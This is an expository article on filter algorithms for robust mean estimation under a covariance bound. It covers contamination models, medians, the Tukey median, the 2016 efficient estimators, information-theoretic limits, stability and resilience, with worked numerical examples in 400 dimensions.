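# Filter algorithms for robust mean estimation and regression under a covariance bound

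## The problem of corrupted data in high dimensions

Robust mean estimation is the problem of estimating a population's average when some of the data are wrong. The errors come from faulty instruments, clerical mistakes, samples from other populations, and sometimes people trying to skew the estimate. Statisticians have studied the problem since the 1960s and solved it early for single numbers. For data with many coordinates, every method before 2016 either needed computing time exponential in the number of coordinates or had an error that grew with that number. Filter algorithms avoid both problems by repeatedly removing or down-weighting points that lie far out along the direction of largest variance.

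The data are n points, each a list of d numbers, such as d measurements for each of n hospital patients. The mean μ is the list of population averages of the d measurements. An estimate μ̂ has Euclidean error ‖μ̂ − μ‖, the square root of the sum of the squared errors in the coordinates. Small errors add up across coordinates, so an estimate that is off by 0.05 in each of 400 coordinates has a Euclidean error of 0.05 × √400 = 1.

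The covariance matrix Σ describes the spread of the data around the mean μ. It is a d × d matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the average product of the deviations of coordinates i and j from their means. It determines the variance in every direction. If v is a vector of length one, the projections v·x of the data points x onto v have variance vᵀΣv. This variance is largest when v is an eigenvector of Σ with the largest eigenvalue (an eigenvector is a vector that the matrix stretches without turning). The largest variance equals that eigenvalue, which is called the spectral norm of Σ and written ‖Σ‖. A covariance bound σ² is the assumption that ‖Σ‖ is at most σ², so the clean data have a standard deviation of at most σ in every direction. The standard test case is the Gaussian distribution N(μ, I), whose d coordinates are independent and normal with variance 1, and whose variance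 is therefore 1 in every direction.

On clean data with variance at most 1 in every direction, the ordinary average has error of order √(d/n), and no estimator improves on that order (Kamath, 2024, *The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics*). With d = 400 coordinates and n = 40,000 samples, the error is about 0.1.

### What the adversary may do

Huber, in *Robust Estimation of a Location Parameter* (1964, reprinted 1992), proposed the oldest model of corruption still in use. Each sample comes with probability 1 − ε from the distribution of interest, X, and with probability ε from a noise distribution N of the adversary's choosing, so that the data follow the mixture

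P = (1 − ε)X + εN.

The adversary must fix N before anyone draws the data, and can only add bad points, not remove good ones. Hampel (1992), in *Introduction to Huber (1964) Robust Estimation of a Location Parameter*, credits Huber with the first encompassing mathematical definitions of what it means for a model to hold approximately, and dates the theory of robustness from them. Huber's criterion was narrower than the one in use now. As *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics* (2024) points out, it was the estimator's worst-case variance in large samples, with X normal and N symmetric. Because symmetric noise does not move the centre, this criterion leaves out the systematic shift that an adversary can cause by putting all the bad points on one side, which is the main difficulty in high dimensions.

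A stronger adversary may choose any distribution Y within total variation distance ε of X. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that X and Y assign to the same event. The adversary can remove probability as well as add it, for instance by moving the top ε of the distribution's mass elsewhere. It must still choose Y before seeing a sample.

*Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (Diakonikolas and Kane, 2019) defines the strong contamination model, which starts with n clean samples. An adversary inspects all of them and replaces up to εn of its choice with arbitrary points. The result is an ε-corrupted sample. The remaining clean points are called inliers, and the adversary's points are called outliers. Even the inliers can be biased, since the adversary may have removed the clean points that would have balanced them.

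An adversary of this kind can imitate one who works with total variation. Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2016), in *Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability*, give a short proof. If X and Y are at total variation distance ε, there are noise distributions N₁ and N₂ and fractions ε₁ + ε₂ = ε such that

(1 − ε₁)Y + ε₁N₁ = (1 − ε₂)X + ε₂N₂.

Starting from clean draws of X, the adversary replaces each with probability ε₂ by a draw from N₂. The sample now follows the right-hand side, so one can equally regard it as a sample from the left-hand side, and the adversary replaces the part that belongs to N₁ with fresh draws from Y. What remains is a clean-looking sample from Y, at the price of about εn replacements. (Their version of the adversary makes a random number of replacements with average εn, which for large n is almost never above 2εn.)

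An algorithm that withstands strong contamination therefore withstands the other two. When estimating a Gaussian mean, the extra power helps the adversary little. According to *Confidence regions and minimax rates in outlier-robust estimation on the probability simplex* (2019), the best achievable errors under adversarial contamination and under Huber's model differ by at most a logarithmic factor.

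### One dimension

Suppose each sample is a single number drawn from a normal distribution with variance 1. An adversary who moves one of the n samples by a distance L moves the average by L/n, and L can be arbitrarily large. The breakdown point of an estimator is the smallest fraction of samples an adversary must corrupt to move the estimate arbitrarily far from the truth, and for the average it is 1/n.

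The median depends on the ranks of the points, so an adversary gains nothing by moving outliers further away. The worst attack moves εn points from below the median to above it, which makes the new median the clean point of rank (1/2 + ε)n. With ε = 0.05, this is the 55th percentile of the clean data, 0.126 standard deviations from the true centre. If the adversary instead replaces randomly chosen points with points far to the right, the median moves only to the 52.6th percentile, or 0.066 standard deviations from the centre.

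Kamath states that, for any ε below 1/3, the median of an ε-corrupted normal sample is within order 1/√n + ε of the true mean with probability 95%. More data shrinks the first term but not the second. No estimator can achieve error below order ε in this setting, so in one dimension the median is optimal up to constants.

### Outliers at an ordinary distance

In high dimensions, removing outliers and averaging the remaining points works against corrupted points that are extremely far out, but it fails against those at a moderate distance because the clean points are themselves far from their mean.

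Suppose d = 400, ε = 0.05 and the clean data come from N(μ, I), so σ = 1. The squared distance of a clean point from μ is a sum of 400 squared standard normal deviations, so it has mean 400 and standard deviation √800, about 28. The distance itself is therefore close to √400 = 20. Nearly all clean points lie between 18 and 22 units from μ, and a point at μ would be atypical.

Now the adversary replaces 5% of the points, chosen at random, and puts all the replacements at one spot 20 units from μ in some direction v. A rule that discards points too far from the centre keeps them, since a threshold tight enough to remove them would also remove about half the clean data. The average moves by 0.05 × 20 = 1, which is ten times the sampling error of about 0.1 with 40,000 samples. Collecting more data does not reduce this shift. For general d and ε, the shift is ε√d.

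Diakonikolas and Kane describe the dilemma this creates. Outliers at distance √d can do real harm, but if the adversary scatters them in random directions, it may be impossible even in principle to tell them from inliers. Scattered outliers, however, have little effect on the mean. If each of the 2,000 outliers in the example lay 20 units out in its own random direction, their average would have length about 20/√2000 ≈ 0.45, and they would move the overall mean by only about 0.05 × 0.45 ≈ 0.02. To do damage, the outliers must share a direction. Along the shared direction v in the example, the clean data have a standard deviation of 1 and the outliers lie at 20, so they would be easy to remove if v were known. An estimator therefore only needs to find the directions in which many outliers together shift the mean, rather than detect every outlier.

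### Two medians that are easy to compute

The median works for single numbers, and its simplest extension to d dimensions is the coordinate-wise median, which takes the median of each coordinate separately. The error in each coordinate is of order ε, but the errors across all d coordinates can combine to a Euclidean error of order ε√d.

If the adversary in the example chooses v along the diagonal, the point 20 units out exceeds μ by exactly 1 in every coordinate, which looks unremarkable in each. The median of each coordinate moves by 0.066, as in one dimension, so the Euclidean error is 0.066 × 20 = 1.32, somewhat larger than the error of the plain average.

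The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to the data points, and a computer can find it quickly even in high dimensions. Each data point can be thought of as pulling a candidate towards itself with the same strength, whatever its distance, and the geometric median is where these pulls cancel. Suppose the pulls are scaled so that their strengths sum to 1, and the candidate moves from μ by a distance t towards the outliers. The outliers pull it further out with a total strength of 0.05. The inliers are about 20 units away and almost all at right angles to v, so only a fraction t/20 of each inlier's pull points back towards μ, for a total of 0.95 × t/20. This equals the outliers' pull at t ≈ 1.05. *Agnostic Estimation of Mean and Covariance* (Lai, Rao and Vempala, 2016) uses this balance to prove that the geometric median can err by order ε√d, even with unlimited data.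 Moving the outliers further away would not increase the error, so the geometric median does resist absurd values, but it does not protect against the attack considered here.

### The Tukey median

Tukey (1974), in *Mathematics and the Picturing of Data*, is the source of a better generalisation. Take a candidate point θ and cut the space in two with a flat boundary through θ. One side holds some fraction of the data. The Tukey depth of θ is the smallest such fraction over all possible cuts:

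depth(θ) = min over unit vectors v of the fraction of points x with v·x ≤ v·θ.

A deep point has plenty of data on every side. The Tukey median is the deepest point, and for d = 1 it is the ordinary median.

The definition covers every direction, including the adversary's. In the running example, with unlimited data, μ has depth 0.475, half of the 95% of the points that are clean. A point more than 0.13 units from μ towards the outliers is shallower, because all the outliers lie beyond it but too few inliers do to bring the total to 0.475. Points off to the side are shallower still. The Tukey median therefore errs by at most 0.13, while the other estimators err by 1 or more.

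Chen, Gao and Ren (2015), in *Robust Covariance and Scatter Matrix Estimation under Huber's Contamination Model*, proved that for Gaussian data under Huber's model the squared error of the Tukey median is of order max(d/n, ε²), and that no estimator achieves a better order. The coordinate-wise median has squared error of order d · max(1/n, ε²) in the worst case. It keeps its clean-data accuracy with up to about √n outliers, while the Tukey median does so with up to about √(dn). With 400 coordinates and 40,000 samples, these limits are 200 and 4,000 outliers, ignoring constants.

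The fraction of corrupted data that the Tukey median can tolerate depends on the adversary. Chen and colleagues give a critical fraction of 1/3 under Huber's model, while *When does the Tukey median work?* (2020) gives a breakdown point of 1/4 in high dimensions under total variation corruption. Both are far above the few per cent that matter in most applications.

The Tukey median fails in high dimensions because it takes too long to compute. Finding it is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as a large class of problems for which nobody has a polynomial-time algorithm, and the best known algorithms take time exponential in d. Diakonikolas and Kane describe a related estimator that takes the one-dimensional median along each of a finite net of directions, then solves a large linear programme for a point consistent with all of them. It has the right error, of order ε, but the net needs a number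 of directions exponential in d. For d = 400, even 2⁴⁰⁰ directions would be about 10¹²⁰. Heuristics that approximate the Tukey median lose accuracy as the dimension rises. Chen and colleagues recommended using their own depth-based estimators of the covariance matrix in practice only up to about ten dimensions.

This gap between theory and practice had existed for decades. Kamath quotes a 1997 retrospective in which Huber complained that the newer proposals could not run on "medium sized regression problems", by which he meant a data matrix of about 2000 by 50.

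### The two papers of 2016

The first efficient estimators to escape the factor √d came in April 2016, from two groups working independently.

Lai and colleagues estimate the mean by repeatedly halving the space. They first discard or down-weight points too far from a rough centre, such as the coordinate-wise median. Then they compute the covariance matrix of the remaining points and split the d dimensions into the half with the largest variances and the half with the smallest. In the low-variance half they take the average. This is safe because outliers within distance √d of the centre can add only a limited amount of variance in total. If they shifted the average badly in the low-variance half, they would raise the variance there, and every direction in the other half would have at least as much, which would exceed that limit. They repeat the procedure in the high-variance half until one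 dimension is left, where they use the median.

For d = 400 this takes about nine rounds. Each round's error is of order ε and at right angles to the others, so for Gaussian data with the same variance σ² in every direction, the total error is of order εσ√(log d). For Gaussian data with a general covariance, it is of order √(ε‖Σ‖ log d). The method also applies to non-Gaussian distributions with bounded fourth moments. Lai and colleagues report that their implementation processed 5,000 samples in 500 dimensions within a couple of seconds on a laptop.

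Diakonikolas and colleagues, in a paper whose first version is dated 22 April 2016, removed the error's dependence on dimension altogether. For N(μ, I) under strong contamination, they achieve an error of order ε√(log(1/ε)) in polynomial time, given enough samples, using either a filter or convex programming over weights on the samples. In the running example, √(log(1/ε)) is about 1.7 and √(log d) about 2.4, while √d is 20. Ignoring constants, the two papers' error bounds are close, and both are far smaller than those of earlier efficient algorithms.

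The gap between their error bounds widens when the covariance is unknown. For a Gaussian, Diakonikolas and colleagues still estimate the mean with error nearly proportional to ε, while Lai and colleagues get error proportional to √ε. Diakonikolas and colleagues need more samples, on the order of d²/ε² up to logarithmic factors, because they also learn the covariance.

Both groups built on earlier work. Lai and colleagues took their alternation of outlier removal and projection from Brubaker's work on clustering noisy Gaussian mixtures. Diakonikolas and colleagues cite an older spectral method for learning halfspaces. That method also looked for outliers along directions of large variance, but its error grew with the logarithm of the dimension.

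The 2016 analysis by Diakonikolas and colleagues relied on strong assumptions about the clean data, for example that they were Gaussian or had independent binary coordinates. In 2017 the same group showed that their approach keeps its dimension-free guarantees under much weaker ones.

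## What a covariance bound makes possible

The weaker assumption is a covariance bound, meaning that the clean data have variance at most σ² in every direction. *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2018; first presented in 2017) proves that, under this assumption, an efficient algorithm can estimate the mean from an ε-corrupted sample with error of order σ√ε. Up to a constant factor, no estimator can guarantee a smaller error, however long it runs.

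### Why some assumption is needed

Suppose a population takes the value 0 with probability 1 − ε and an unknown value L with probability ε, so its mean is εL. Clean samples reveal L quickly, since about an ε-fraction of them equal L. But an adversary who may replace an ε-fraction of the samples can change every L to 0, and the data then contain no information about L. (The number of L's in n samples fluctuates around εn, so strictly their probability should be slightly below ε.) With ε = 0.01, the mean is 1 if L is 100 and 10,000 if L is a million, but in both cases the adversary can make every sample 0.

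Diakonikolas and Kane give a family of distributions whose mean is trivial to find without corruption. Each distribution has a single atom, a value with positive probability, which has mass ε and lies exactly at the mean. On clean data, the first value to occur twice is therefore the mean. An adversary who moves the atom elsewhere removes all information about the mean.

In both examples, nobody can tell from the data alone whether a rare value is an error or a genuine part of the population. An estimator can succeed only if an assumption limits how much the rarest ε-fraction of the clean data can contribute to the mean.

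### The σ√ε limit

A variance bound does limit this contribution, but not to zero. The standard proof, which appears in *Sparse Mean Estimation in Adversarial Settings via Incremental Learning* (2023), compares two distributions on the line:

- P₁ always takes the value 0.
- P₂ takes the value 0 with probability 1 − ε and the value σ/√ε with probability ε.

The mean of P₂ is ε × σ/√ε = σ√ε. Its variance is

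ε × σ²/ε − (σ√ε)² = σ²(1 − ε),

so both distributions satisfy the bound σ².

Suppose the observed data follow P₂. The clean data could have come from P₂, with the adversary changing nothing, or from P₁, with the adversary replacing an ε-fraction of the zeros with σ/√ε. The true mean is σ√ε in the first case and 0 in the second. The estimator receives the same data in both cases, so it returns the same number, which must differ from one of the two means by at least σ√ε/2.

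For σ = 1 and ε = 0.01, the distant value is 10, the variance of P₂ is 0.99 and the means are 0 and 0.1. Any estimate is therefore off by at least 0.05 for one of the two distributions. Discarding the points at 10 gives the correct mean if they are errors, but an estimate that is 0.1 too low if they are genuine.

### Larger fractions of corruption

The adversary in this argument only adds points. An adversary who can also remove points can hide a larger difference. According to *Introduction to Robust Statistics*, the opening chapter of a textbook by Diakonikolas and Kane, ε-corruption can make any two distributions within total variation distance 2ε indistinguishable. The adversary makes the data follow an equal mixture of the two, which is within ε of each.

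Chen, Sridharan and Steurer (2024), in *Outlier-robust Mean Estimation near the Breakdown Point via Sum-of-Squares*, use this to find how the limit behaves when ε is large. They again compare a point mass at 0 with a distribution that has one distant value, but give that value a probability of 2ε. If it lies at σ/√(2ε(1 − 2ε)), the variance is exactly σ² and the mean is σ√(2ε/(1 − 2ε)). Half of this difference is

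σ√(ε / (2(1 − 2ε))),

which is of order σ√ε/√(1 − 2ε). For σ = 1 it is 0.07 at ε = 0.01, 0.5 at ε = 0.25, 1.5 at ε = 0.45 and 3.5 at ε = 0.49. At ε = 1/2 it is infinite, because no two distributions are more than 2ε = 1 apart, and the adversary can make any population look like any other. (Efficient algorithms match this order for every ε below 1/2.)

For normal data with variance 1, the same argument gives a limit that grows much more slowly with ε. Two such distributions at total variation distance 2ε have means that differ by twice the distance from the centre to the (1/2 + ε) quantile. Any estimator must therefore err by at least half that difference on one of them, which is 0.025 at ε = 0.01 and 2.3 at ε = 0.49. With unlimited data, the median's worst error equals this limit, so no estimator has a better worst case in one dimension.

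### Why a bound on the variance is enough

The two-distribution argument shows what an adversary can hide under a covariance bound. A short calculation shows that it cannot hide much more.

Look at the clean distribution along one direction and remove any fraction η of it. If the mean of the rest lies a distance s from the original mean, the removed part must balance it on the other side, with a mean at distance s(1 − η)/η. The separation between the two parts alone accounts for a variance of

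(1 − η)s² + η(s(1 − η)/η)² = s²(1 − η)/η.

If a distribution has variance at most σ², removing a fraction η of it moves its mean by at most σ√(η/(1 − η)). Removing 1% moves the mean by at most about 0.1σ.

If two distributions both satisfy the covariance bound and are at total variation distance 2ε, removing a suitable fraction 2ε from each leaves the same distribution. Each mean is within σ√(2ε/(1 − 2ε)) of the mean of this common part, so the two means are at most 2σ√(2ε/(1 − 2ε)) apart. This bound does not depend on the dimension, because the calculation holds in every direction, including the one that joins the two means. *Generalized Resilience and Robust Statistics* (Zhu, Jiao and Steinhardt, 2019) uses the same argument for every distribution whose mean is stable under deletion.

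With unlimited data, this gives an estimator that finds any distribution satisfying the covariance bound within total variation distance ε of the observed one, and returns its mean. The true distribution is one candidate, and every other candidate is within 2ε of it, so the error is at most 2σ√(2ε/(1 − 2ε)). For σ = 1 and ε = 0.01 that is 0.29, four times the lower bound of 0.07. Zhu and colleagues trace such estimators to 1988 work by Donoho and Liu. Searching over all distributions is not practical, but the estimator shows that the covariance bound is enough to estimate the mean to within this error.

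### Why more data do not help

The error of a good estimator goes to zero as the sample grows if the data are clean, but not if a fixed fraction is corrupted, because more samples only describe the corrupted distribution more accurately. If P₁ with outliers and P₂ without them produce identical data, even knowing that distribution exactly is not enough to determine whether the uncorrupted distribution is P₁ or P₂.

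In the running example of 400 coordinates and 40,000 samples, the sampling error of about 0.1 equals σ√ε at ε = 0.01. Using four million samples with the same ε would reduce the sampling error to 0.01 but would not change the error from corruption. Extra data also reduce the error from corruption if they contain no outliers. The number of outliers then stays at 400, so ε falls from 0.01 to 0.0001 and σ√ε falls from 0.1σ to 0.01σ.

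### What stronger assumptions gain

The distant value in P₂ can lie at σ/√ε because a variance bound allows a fraction ε of the clean data to be that far from the mean. For example, 1% of the data can be ten standard deviations away. Under stronger assumptions, the rare values must lie closer to the mean.

Suppose that for some k > 2 the k-th moment E|v·(X − μ)|ᵏ is at most σᵏ in every direction v. Repeat the construction with mass ε at σ/ε^(1/k). The k-th moment about zero is ε × σᵏ/ε = σᵏ, and about the distribution's own mean it is slightly smaller. The mean is now

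ε × σ/ε^(1/k) = σε^(1−1/k).

For k = 4 and ε = 0.01, the distant value falls from 10 to 3.2 and the difference in means from 0.1 to 0.032. Hopkins and Li (2019) state in *How Hard is Robust Mean Estimation?* that an error of this order is achievable, at least in exponential time.

A sub-Gaussian distribution, whose tails in every direction are no heavier than those of a Gaussian, has a bounded kth moment for every k, but the bound grows roughly as (σ√k)ᵏ. For σ = 1, the limit for a given k is then √k · ε^(1−1/k), as in *Outlier-robust moment-estimation via sum-of-squares* (2017). An estimator can use the k that minimizes this limit, k = 2 log(1/ε), which is about 9 at ε = 0.01 and gives a limit of order ε√(log(1/ε)).

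The mean can be estimated slightly more accurately when the data are Gaussian with a known covariance, because the distribution's shape is known exactly. An adversary who alters the tail of a sub-Gaussian distribution can produce another sub-Gaussian distribution with a different mean. In the Gaussian case, the only other candidates are shifted copies of the same distribution, and a shift of δ standard deviations changes about 0.4δ of the distribution's mass.

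The table gives the order of the best possible error for small ε. Its entries agree with those in Hopkins and Li and in *SoS Certifiability of Subgaussian Distributions and its Algorithmic Applications* (Diakonikolas, Hopkins and colleagues, 2024).

| Assumption on the clean data | Order of the best possible error | Value at ε = 0.01, σ = 1, constants omitted |
|---|---|---|
| Covariance at most σ² in every direction | σ√ε | 0.1 |
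| k-th moment at most σᵏ in every direction | σε^(1−1/k) | 0.032 for k = 4 |
| Sub-Gaussian | σε√(log(1/ε)) | 0.021 |
| Gaussian, covariance σ²I | σε | 0.01 |

The constants differ between rows, so the last column is only a rough guide to the ratios. Replacing the covariance bound with the full Gaussian assumption reduces the error by a factor of about ten at ε = 0.01 and about a hundred at ε = 0.0001. The errors in the table are limits for estimators with unlimited computing time, and efficient algorithms cannot always reach those below √ε.

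### What the bound permits and rules out

A covariance bound permits heavy tails. Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom has a variance of 3 but an infinite third absolute moment, so it satisfies the first assumption in the table and none of the others. The data can also be discrete or skewed, and the analyst doesn't need to know the distribution's shape or covariance matrix.

The median of a skewed distribution can be far from its mean. A population that takes the value 0 with probability 0.6 and 1 with probability 0.4 has a mean of 0.4 and a median of 0, so the median is off by 0.4 even before an adversary corrupts any data. The guarantee for the Tukey median relies on symmetry, so it does not apply here either. Diakonikolas and Kane therefore replace the median along each direction with a trimmed mean in their exponential-time estimator. The trimmed mean discards the most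 extreme values before averaging, and the resulting error is of order σ√ε.

The coordinates may depend on one another, but strong dependence makes σ larger. A bound on each coordinate's variance therefore does not guarantee the same bound in every direction. Suppose each of 400 coordinates has variance 1 and every pair has a correlation of 0.05. Along the diagonal direction the correlations add up, giving a variance of 1 + 399 × 0.05 ≈ 21, so the smallest valid σ is about 4.6 rather than 1.

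A covariance bound rules out distributions with infinite variance, such as a Pareto distribution whose tail exponent is between 1 and 2. Some of these distributions' means can still be estimated, but with a larger error. If only moments of order 1 + α are bounded, for some α between 0 and 1, the achievable error is of order ε^(α/(1+α)), according to *Robust Mean Estimation Without Moments for Symmetric Distributions* (2023). At α = 1/2 and ε = 0.01, this is about 0.22. That paper assumes symmetry instead of bounded moments.

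One also has to know something about either σ or ε. Suppose 99% of the values in a very large dataset are 0 and 1% are 10. If the data are clean, then ε = 0, so an error of order σ√ε requires an estimate of exactly 0.1. If the true population is a constant 0 and the adversary added the tens, then σ = 0, and the estimate must be exactly 0. No estimate meets both requirements. In one dimension, knowing either σ or ε is enough. If ε is known, one can trim a suitable fraction of the points from each end. When σ is known instead, *Introduction to Robust Statistics* suggests discarding equal numbers of points from both ends until the variance of the rest is small enough, then averaging.

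### Directional and total variance

The total variance of a distribution is the sum of its coordinates' variances, which is the trace tr(Σ) of its covariance matrix Σ. It also equals the average squared distance of a point from the mean. For N(μ, I) in 400 dimensions, the total variance is 400.

A bound on the total variance is much less useful against an adversary than a bound on the variance in every direction. A total variance of at most T² may lie entirely in one direction. A distribution with mass ε at distance T/√ε in that direction, and the rest at 0, has a mean of length T√ε. With T = 20 and ε = 0.01 this length is 2, whereas the same construction under a bound of 1 on each directional variance gives 0.1.

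If a rule removes points based only on their distance from the centre, the remaining outliers can shift the average by ε√d on Gaussian data, and by more under a covariance bound. When the variance is at most 1 in every direction and there are 400 dimensions, up to 1% of the clean points may lie 200 units from the mean. A rule that keeps these points must also keep outliers at that distance. If such outliers make up 1% of the data and lie in the same direction, they shift the average by 0.01 × 200 = 2. For general d and ε the shift is √(εd), the order of error that Hopkins and Li give for pruning points individually.

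Total variance does determine the sampling error, since the average of n clean samples has an expected squared error of exactly tr(Σ)/n, as Chen, Sridharan and Steurer derive. The effective rank, tr(Σ)/‖Σ‖, compares the total variance with the largest directional variance and is at most d. In the example with correlations of 0.05, the total variance is still 400, so the sampling error with 40,000 samples remains about 0.1. But the effective rank falls from 400 to about 19, and at ε = 0.01 the error from corruption rises from order 0.1 to order 0.46.

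## How a small sample covariance certifies the mean

The estimator that searches over all distributions is impractical, so filters use the largest eigenvalue of the sample covariance matrix, which a computer can find quickly. If this eigenvalue is small, the average of the data is close to the true mean, even though some of the data are corrupted.

Outliers can move the average only if they lie far out on the same side, which also increases the variance. If a fraction ε of the points shifts the average by s in some direction, those points must lie about s/ε beyond the rest. Variance grows with the square of the distance, so they add about ε(s/ε)² = s²/ε to the variance in that direction. With ε = 0.05, a shift of 0.1 adds 0.2, while a shift of 1 adds 20.

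### Splitting the covariance

To make this exact, let the corrupted sample have mean μ_T and covariance Σ_T. A fraction 1 − ε of it consists of inliers, with mean μ_in and covariance Σ_in. The other ε are outliers, with mean μ_out and covariance Σ_out. Write Δ = μ_out − μ_in for the gap between the two means. Then

Σ_T = (1 − ε)Σ_in + εΣ_out + ε(1 − ε)ΔΔᵀ.

The first two terms describe the spread of each group around its own mean, and the third describes the separation between the groups. The overall mean is μ_T = μ_in + εΔ, which is ε‖Δ‖ away from the inliers' mean and (1 − ε)‖Δ‖ away from the outliers' mean. In the direction of Δ, the separation therefore contributes a variance of

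(1 − ε)(ε‖Δ‖)² + ε((1 − ε)‖Δ‖)² = ε(1 − ε)‖Δ‖².

Let λ be the largest eigenvalue of Σ_T. No direction has a variance above λ, and the first two terms cannot be negative, so ε(1 − ε)‖Δ‖² ≤ λ. The outliers shift the average by ε‖Δ‖, which gives

‖μ_T − μ_in‖ ≤ √(ελ/(1 − ε)).

For ε = 0.05 and λ = 2, the shift is at most 0.32. The bound does not depend on the dimension and requires no assumption about how either group is distributed.

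The bound is also the best possible in terms of ε and λ alone. Suppose 99% of the data are at 0 and 1% are outliers at 10. The variance is then 0.99, so the bound is √(0.01 × 0.99/0.99) = 0.1, which is exactly how far the outliers move the average.

### The attack in 400 dimensions

In the running example, the adversary places 5% of the 40,000 points at one spot 20 units from μ in a direction v. Before the attack, the sample variance is between about 0.8 and 1.2 in every direction. After it, the variance along v is

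0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 0 + 0.05 × 0.95 × 20² ≈ 20.

The bound on the shift is then 1.02, and the actual shift is 1.

Still, no single point looks unusual, and if v is the diagonal, the variance of each coordinate stays at 0.95 + 0.0475 ≈ 1. But the attack gives every pair of coordinates a correlation of about 0.048, and along the diagonal these add up to a variance of about 1 + 399 × 0.048 ≈ 20. The eigenvector for this eigenvalue is very nearly v, so the same computation also finds the direction of the attack.

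A clean population whose coordinates all have pairwise correlations of 0.05 has almost the same covariance matrix. Its smallest valid σ² is about 21, and an analyst who assumed that value would have no reason to reject an eigenvalue of 20, because an eigenvalue is large or small only relative to the assumed σ². The guarantee would still be correct, because the best possible error is of order σ√ε, which here is 4.6 × 0.22 ≈ 1.

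### Stability

The inequality above limits the distance from the average to the inliers' mean, but the inliers' mean may also be wrong, because the adversary chose which clean points to remove. In the earlier example where the adversary changes every rare value L to 0, the corrupted data have no variance, yet their average is wrong. The guarantee therefore also needs an assumption about the clean sample.

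The standard assumption is stability, which Diakonikolas and Kane define for σ = 1. Diakonikolas, Kane and Pensia (2020), in *Outlier Robust Mean Estimation with Subgaussian Rates via Stability*, write the scale σ² into the definition. For 0 < ε < 1/2 and δ ≥ ε, a finite set S is (ε, δ)-stable with respect to μ and σ² if every subset S′ with at least (1 − ε)|S| points meets two conditions:

1. The mean of S′ is within σδ of μ.
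2. In every direction v, the average of (v·(x − μ))² over S′ differs from σ² by at most σ²δ²/ε.

Under the first condition, an adversary who deletes any ε-fraction of the clean sample cannot move its mean far. Under the second, such deletions cannot change the sample's variance much in any direction, measured around μ rather than the subset's own mean. The two tolerances match, since δ²/ε is the variance that a fraction ε of the points adds when it shifts the mean by δ. Dividing the data by σ reduces the general case to σ = 1, and multiplying the final estimate by σ restores the original scale.

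With ε = 0.05 and unlimited data from N(μ, I), deleting the top 5% along some direction moves the mean by 0.109. Deleting the most extreme 5%, half from each end, lowers the variance from 1 to 0.76. Both changes are within the tolerances for δ = 0.11, which are 0.11 for the mean and 0.24 for the variance. By contrast, deleting the rare values of P₂, the two-valued distribution behind the σ√ε limit, moves its mean by √ε ≈ 0.22, so P₂ is stable only for δ of at least √ε.

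That is the worst case under a covariance bound, up to a constant. When δ is of order √ε, the tolerance δ²/ε is a constant, so the second condition only requires the variance to stay below a constant multiple of σ² and sets no effective lower limit. This suits the covariance bound, which allows the clean data to have no variance in some directions.

The first condition closes the gap in the proof. For σ = 1, the inliers' mean is within δ of μ, so

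‖μ_T − μ‖ ≤ δ + √(ελ/(1 − ε)).

Suppose a clean sample has an average within 0.1 of μ and a variance of at most 1.2 in every direction. Removing 5% of it moves its mean by at most √(1.2 × 0.05/0.95) ≈ 0.25. If the covariance of the corrupted sample has a largest eigenvalue of 2, the same bound with 2 in place of 1.2 gives 0.32. The corrupted sample's average is therefore within 0.1 + 0.25 + 0.32 = 0.67 of μ, whatever the dimension.

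### What a known covariance adds

The certificate of Diakonikolas and Kane also uses the lower limit in the second condition. If the inliers must have a variance close to 1 in every direction, the outliers can contribute only the rest of the sample variance. Suppose the inliers' variance along Δ is exactly 1 and the largest eigenvalue is 2. The outliers then contribute at most 2 − 0.95 = 1.05, and the bound on the shift falls from 0.32 to √(0.05 × 1.05/0.95) ≈ 0.24. In general, if the largest eigenvalue is 1 + γ, the error is of order δ + √(εγ).

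The gain is greater for small ε. For Gaussian data with covariance I, δ is of order ε√(log(1/ε)), and the inliers' variance can differ from 1 by order ε log(1/ε). Once γ falls to order ε log(1/ε), the error is of order ε√(log(1/ε)) rather than √ε.

With only an upper bound on the covariance, we cannot subtract any inlier variance from the total variance along Δ, because the inliers' variance in that direction may be 0. In that case, as in the example with 99% of the data at 0, the outliers can account for all of the variance. The average may therefore be wrong by about σ√ε even if the largest eigenvalue is exactly σ².

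### When the whole clean sample is not stable

A clean sample can be unstable even when the population covariance is bounded. Consider a distribution in 400 dimensions whose draws nearly always equal its mean. With probability 1/40,000, a draw instead lands 4,000 units from the mean, along a coordinate axis chosen at random and with a random sign. The variance in every direction is 4,000²/(40,000 × 400) = 1. A clean sample of 40,000 contains at least one distant point with probability 63%, and a single one adds 4,000²/40,000 = 400 to the sample variance along its axis. The largest eigenvalue of the sample covariance is then about 400.

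Deleting the distant point solves the problem, and a similar fix works in general. Diakonikolas and colleagues prove that, except with exponentially small probability, a large sample from any distribution with a covariance bound contains a stable subset that omits only a fraction of order ε of the points. Its δ is of order √ε once the sample is large enough relative to the dimension. In the analysis, counting the omitted clean points as outliers then raises ε by a constant factor.

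The proof is simpler than the definition suggests, because under a covariance bound it is enough to find one large set whose mean is close to μ and whose variance around μ is at most a constant in every direction. Its large subsets do not have to be checked separately, because deleting a fraction ε of the set raises the average squared distance from μ in any direction by a factor of at most 1/(1 − ε) and moves the mean by at most order √ε. The first bound holds because the sum of squared distances cannot grow and the number of points falls only by a factor of 1 − ε. The second follows from the same calculation as for a distribution.

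### Resilience

*Resilience* (Steinhardt, Charikar and Valiant, 2017) studies a weaker condition that keeps only the first stability condition, the one on means. A set is (s, ε)-resilient around μ if every subset with at least a fraction 1 − ε of its points has a mean within s of μ.

Resilience is enough to estimate the mean if computing time does not matter. Suppose a corrupted sample of n points contains a resilient set S of (1 − ε)n clean points. The estimator finds any resilient set S′ of the same size and returns the point around which S′ is resilient. S and S′ share at least (1 − 2ε)n points, so the common part omits at most a fraction ε/(1 − ε) of either set. If both sets are resilient to losing that fraction, the mean of the common part is within s of both centres, and the estimate is within 2s of μ. For n = 40,000 and ε = 0.05, both sets have 38,000 points and share at least 36,000.

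This is not a practical algorithm, because with the same numbers there are more than 10³⁴⁰⁰ ways to choose 38,000 points out of 40,000. Checking even one candidate is difficult, since it requires showing that no allowed deletion moves the mean too far in any direction. Checking a variance bound requires only a single eigenvalue.

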